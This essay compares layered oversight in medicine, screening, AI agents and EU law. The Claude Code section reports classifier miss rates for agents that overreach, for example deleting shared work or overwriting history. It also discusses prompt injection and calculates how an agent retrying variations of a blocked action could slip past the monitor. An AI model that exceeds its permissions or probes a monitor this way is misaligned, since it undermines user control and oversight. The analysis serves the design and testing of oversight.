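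In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning that did not depend on the system's own confidence. They randomly divided 72 physicians, all with training in AI, into two groups. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

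Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is good evidence that the warnings helped in these conditions, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. Because the physicians got the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light together, the comparison can't show which helped.

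The warnings might help less in a clinic if fewer recommendations are wrong there than in the trial, where half were wrong. Suppose a red light appears for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, about 88% of red lights are correct. If 5% are wrong, only 27% of red lights are correct, and physicians could learn to ignore them.

The light is itself a classifier, so it may be wrong in the same cases as ChatGPT. Yang found that language models from different companies often missed the same dangerous actions. Three models may easily catch an error that a researcher planted, but give a green light to a mistake that all of them would make. A trial using errors ChatGPT made on its own would test this.

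### A second reader who doesn't know the first answer

European breast-screening programmes usually have two people read each mammogram. Some blind the second reader by hiding the first reader's decision. This is meant to remove one source of dependence, the influence of the first decision, but both readers still see the same images.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, among 99,013 Dutch screenings, the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. Recalls by the blinded second reader alone led to 82 more, along with 530 false alarms. About one in seven of the second reader's extra recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in five of the first reader's.

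Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of blinding second readers to the first reader's decision in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using records of 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if they knew about the recall and 69.8% if they didn't. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Knowing the first decision therefore seems to have made second readers more willing to agree with a recall, but no less willing to recall a woman the first reader had not.

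In England, a disagreement between readers goes to a third reader or a group. A second reader who agrees too readily with a recall can therefore prevent a useful further check. Centres where second readers could not see the first reader's decision recalled slightly fewer women (3.96%, compared with 4.16%) and found cancer at about the same rate. Part of the difference must have another cause, because first readers, who have no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women at those centres. However, six centres that used both blinded and unblinded reading showed a similar pattern.

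By contrast, a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found that blinded double reading detected 83% of cancers and unblinded reading detected 76%. The programme alternated between the methods each month, which makes differences between clinics a less likely explanation. It also recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, so blinding increased recalls there instead of reducing them. The effect of separating two reviewers depends on what the organisation does when they disagree.

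### AI-supported screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden compared double reading with a design that deliberately lets software influence the reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

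In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks at first, and radiologists were told to display them only at the end of their reading.

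The researchers wanted the visible scores to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman when the score is low and less likely to dismiss a cancer when it is high. Under signal detection theory, radiologists should shift their cutoffs in this way. This shift also makes their failures depend more on the software's, since a low score for a woman with cancer could mislead the only person who reads her images.

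*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cases.

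| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. This is much stronger evidence about how the two layers perform together than a laboratory experiment could give. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are especially useful evidence because they include some of the dangerous cases that every layer missed. The count is imperfect, since some of these cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time of screening.

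The evidence that AI support reduced misses is weaker than the evidence that it increased detection. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and they did.

The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, should also be interpreted with care. If screening had found the same 338 cancers in the AI group but there had still been 93 interval cancers, the share would have been 78.4%. More than two thirds of the rise therefore comes from extra detections rather than fewer interval cancers. Some of those detections may have spared women a later and more dangerous diagnosis, but others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive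 kind of early cancer, which is reassuring, but longer follow-up would give a clearer answer.

The software labeled 655 examinations "extra-high risk," and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit such overrides with keeping false alarms down. That is plausible, but whether the roughly 400 dismissals were right depends on how many of those women had cancer.

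MASAI compared whole designs, so it can't separate the effects of the risk scores, the marks and the second readings. It also doesn't show that the software and the radiologists failed independently. A clinic can prefer the design that performed better even without independence, but it needs to know whether the result will hold in other settings. The trial used one product, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, in a programme that recalls few women by international standards.

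Performance may also have changed during the trial. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and perhaps came to trust it more. More trust helps while the software works well but could hide a later decline. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method. Those regions will no longer have a comparison group, and a problem can take up to two years to show up in interval cancers.

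### Taking people out of routine approvals

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Anthropic chose nearly the opposite design for its coding agent, Claude Code, because users were accepting 93% of its permission requests and some had stopped reading them carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that asks a person only after repeated problems.

Fixed rules apply first, and they let the agent read and search files without a check and edit files within the user's project, where the user can review the changes later. A classifier checks nearly everything else, including system commands and requests to outside services. When a user turns the mode on, the software also cancels any earlier permission broad enough to let the agent run any code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier.

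The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons at greater length, but only about actions the first has flagged. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
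|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Like a reviewer who sees only flagged cases, the second stage can't catch anything the first stage missed. It removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also wrongly clears about one in nine of the overreaching actions the first stage caught. In an overreaching action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up.

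The 17% is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

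Anthropic also limits the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations and the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision, and prevents instructions hidden in a web page from misleading the classifier as well as the agent. However, the classifier may lack the context to tell whether the agent has chosen the right file or job. In Anthropic's tests, adding the excluded material made the classifier worse at catching overreach.

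A separate program scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions. Anthropic argues that getting past both this program and the classifier is much harder than getting past either one alone. This is likely, since the two receive different information, but Anthropic does not report how often both miss the same attack.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Requests for help are therefore rare and more likely to reflect a real problem, which should reduce alarm fatigue.

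However, the human layer doesn't catch what the classifier misses, because only blocks count towards the limit. Suppose an agent tries three variations of a dangerous action, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds before a person is alerted is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real chance would be lower if the classifier judged similar attempts alike. The software also tells the agent not to work around a block, but a limit on consecutive blocks still gives a persistent agent more than one chance.

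Anthropic describes the mode as a clear improvement for people who had turned off permission requests, and as arguably a step backwards for those who carefully check each one. It advises against using the mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. In the company's later study, 1,053 testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, which suggests that few people check requests carefully during ordinary work. This result doesn't undermine the advice, because reviewing one important change with time to think is a different task from approving the fiftieth request of the afternoon.

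### Cancellations that bind everyone

When the classifier blocks a command, the software prevents it from running. This is one advantage over the cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School, where the cancellation was a message that a principal could overlook.

Anthropic does not apply this principle everywhere. When the agent delegates work to other agents, the classifier reviews what they did before their results come back. If the classifier finds a problem, the system adds a warning but still passes the results on. This preserves useful work when the classifier is wrong, but it protects the user only if the receiving agent heeds the warning.

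Making a reviewer's cancellation binding reduces needless action after a false alarm. It doesn't help with cases the classifier missed, and it adds misses if the reviewer cancels a correct flag. No experiment has measured this trade-off for gun alerts, so the argument for binding cancellations rests mainly on how the Kenwood error spread. A school could measure both effects in drills.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

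The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. In the amended text, *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

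Awareness of automation bias offers modest protection. Teaching students in Skitka's study about the bias reduced their errors of commission but not of omission. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that the law focuses on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Only the employer can give reviewers more time for each case, and a warning in the provider's manual doesn't change that.

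Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Since both must confirm, the rule protects against false matches but not missed ones. Its protection depends on how independent the two checks are. Results from English breast screening suggest that a second checker who knows the first has confirmed a match may agree too easily, and hiding the first decision would not help if both relied on the same blurred photograph.

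An exception applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can treat the second check as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

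Even then, Article 14 will not set a minimum catch rate for overseers or require a test of how often they correct the system. Providers must assess in their technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs, but they can do this with a reasoned description and no measurements. A regulator could argue that showing a system is "effectively overseen" requires such measurements, though the article doesn't say so. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with this requirement. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but would need an experiment to find out whether a reviewer would press it at the right moment.

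The chemical industry's criteria for counting an operator as a protection layer are more demanding, because they require evidence that the layer works.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

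The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

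The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If it had ruled otherwise, the applicant could have faced a lender that couldn't explain the score and an agency that claimed to have decided nothing.

Under the ruling, the score's actual influence matters more than whether a person makes the final decision. That influence is hard to measure. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show how much VioGén influenced them, because officers may often have reached the same view unaided.

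The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a lender that says its staff make the decisions should have evidence that they do. But a record that staff examined each application and sometimes departed from the score would not establish whether they departed from it in the right cases, a question that the GDPR, like Article 14, leaves open.

### Green's objection and the EDPS's conditions

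Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, considers rules of this kind harmful as well as incomplete. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that requiring it anyway lets an agency defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and lets the agency and the developer shift responsibility to front-line staff.

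The EDPS is more hopeful about what good design can achieve. Drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), it says effective oversight requires an operator with a means to intervene, the relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated income comparisons to demand money from welfare recipients, shows why intentions matter. Staff could in theory have stopped wrongful demands, but management's targets rewarded them for the number of notices they processed.

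Training individual reviewers may not fix such a problem. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals received recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The four conditions help explain why oversight fails, but meeting them doesn't guarantee success. The Greek teachers failed to correct an obviously wrong grade, which supports Green's doubts, while the Allegheny County workers spotted wrong risk scores, which supports the EDPS. Green's claim about human ability is therefore too sweeping, but Green is right that nobody should assume the ability exists.

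The EDPS's position on legitimacy is close to Green's. The EDPS warns that relying on human operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and says that organisations should reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. It also calls for standard measures of how well overseers perform. The main difference is that the EDPS offers guidance that organisations may follow when they set up oversight, while Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The agency's case would then go to public review.

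Of these proposals and rules, only Green's would make use of the system conditional on evidence that the human layer works, and it is not law. Meeting that condition would be demanding but feasible. A police force that wanted two officers to check face matches could slip known false matches into their work, keep each officer's answer from the other, and publish how many false matches both confirmed. It would also have to publish how many true matches they rejected.
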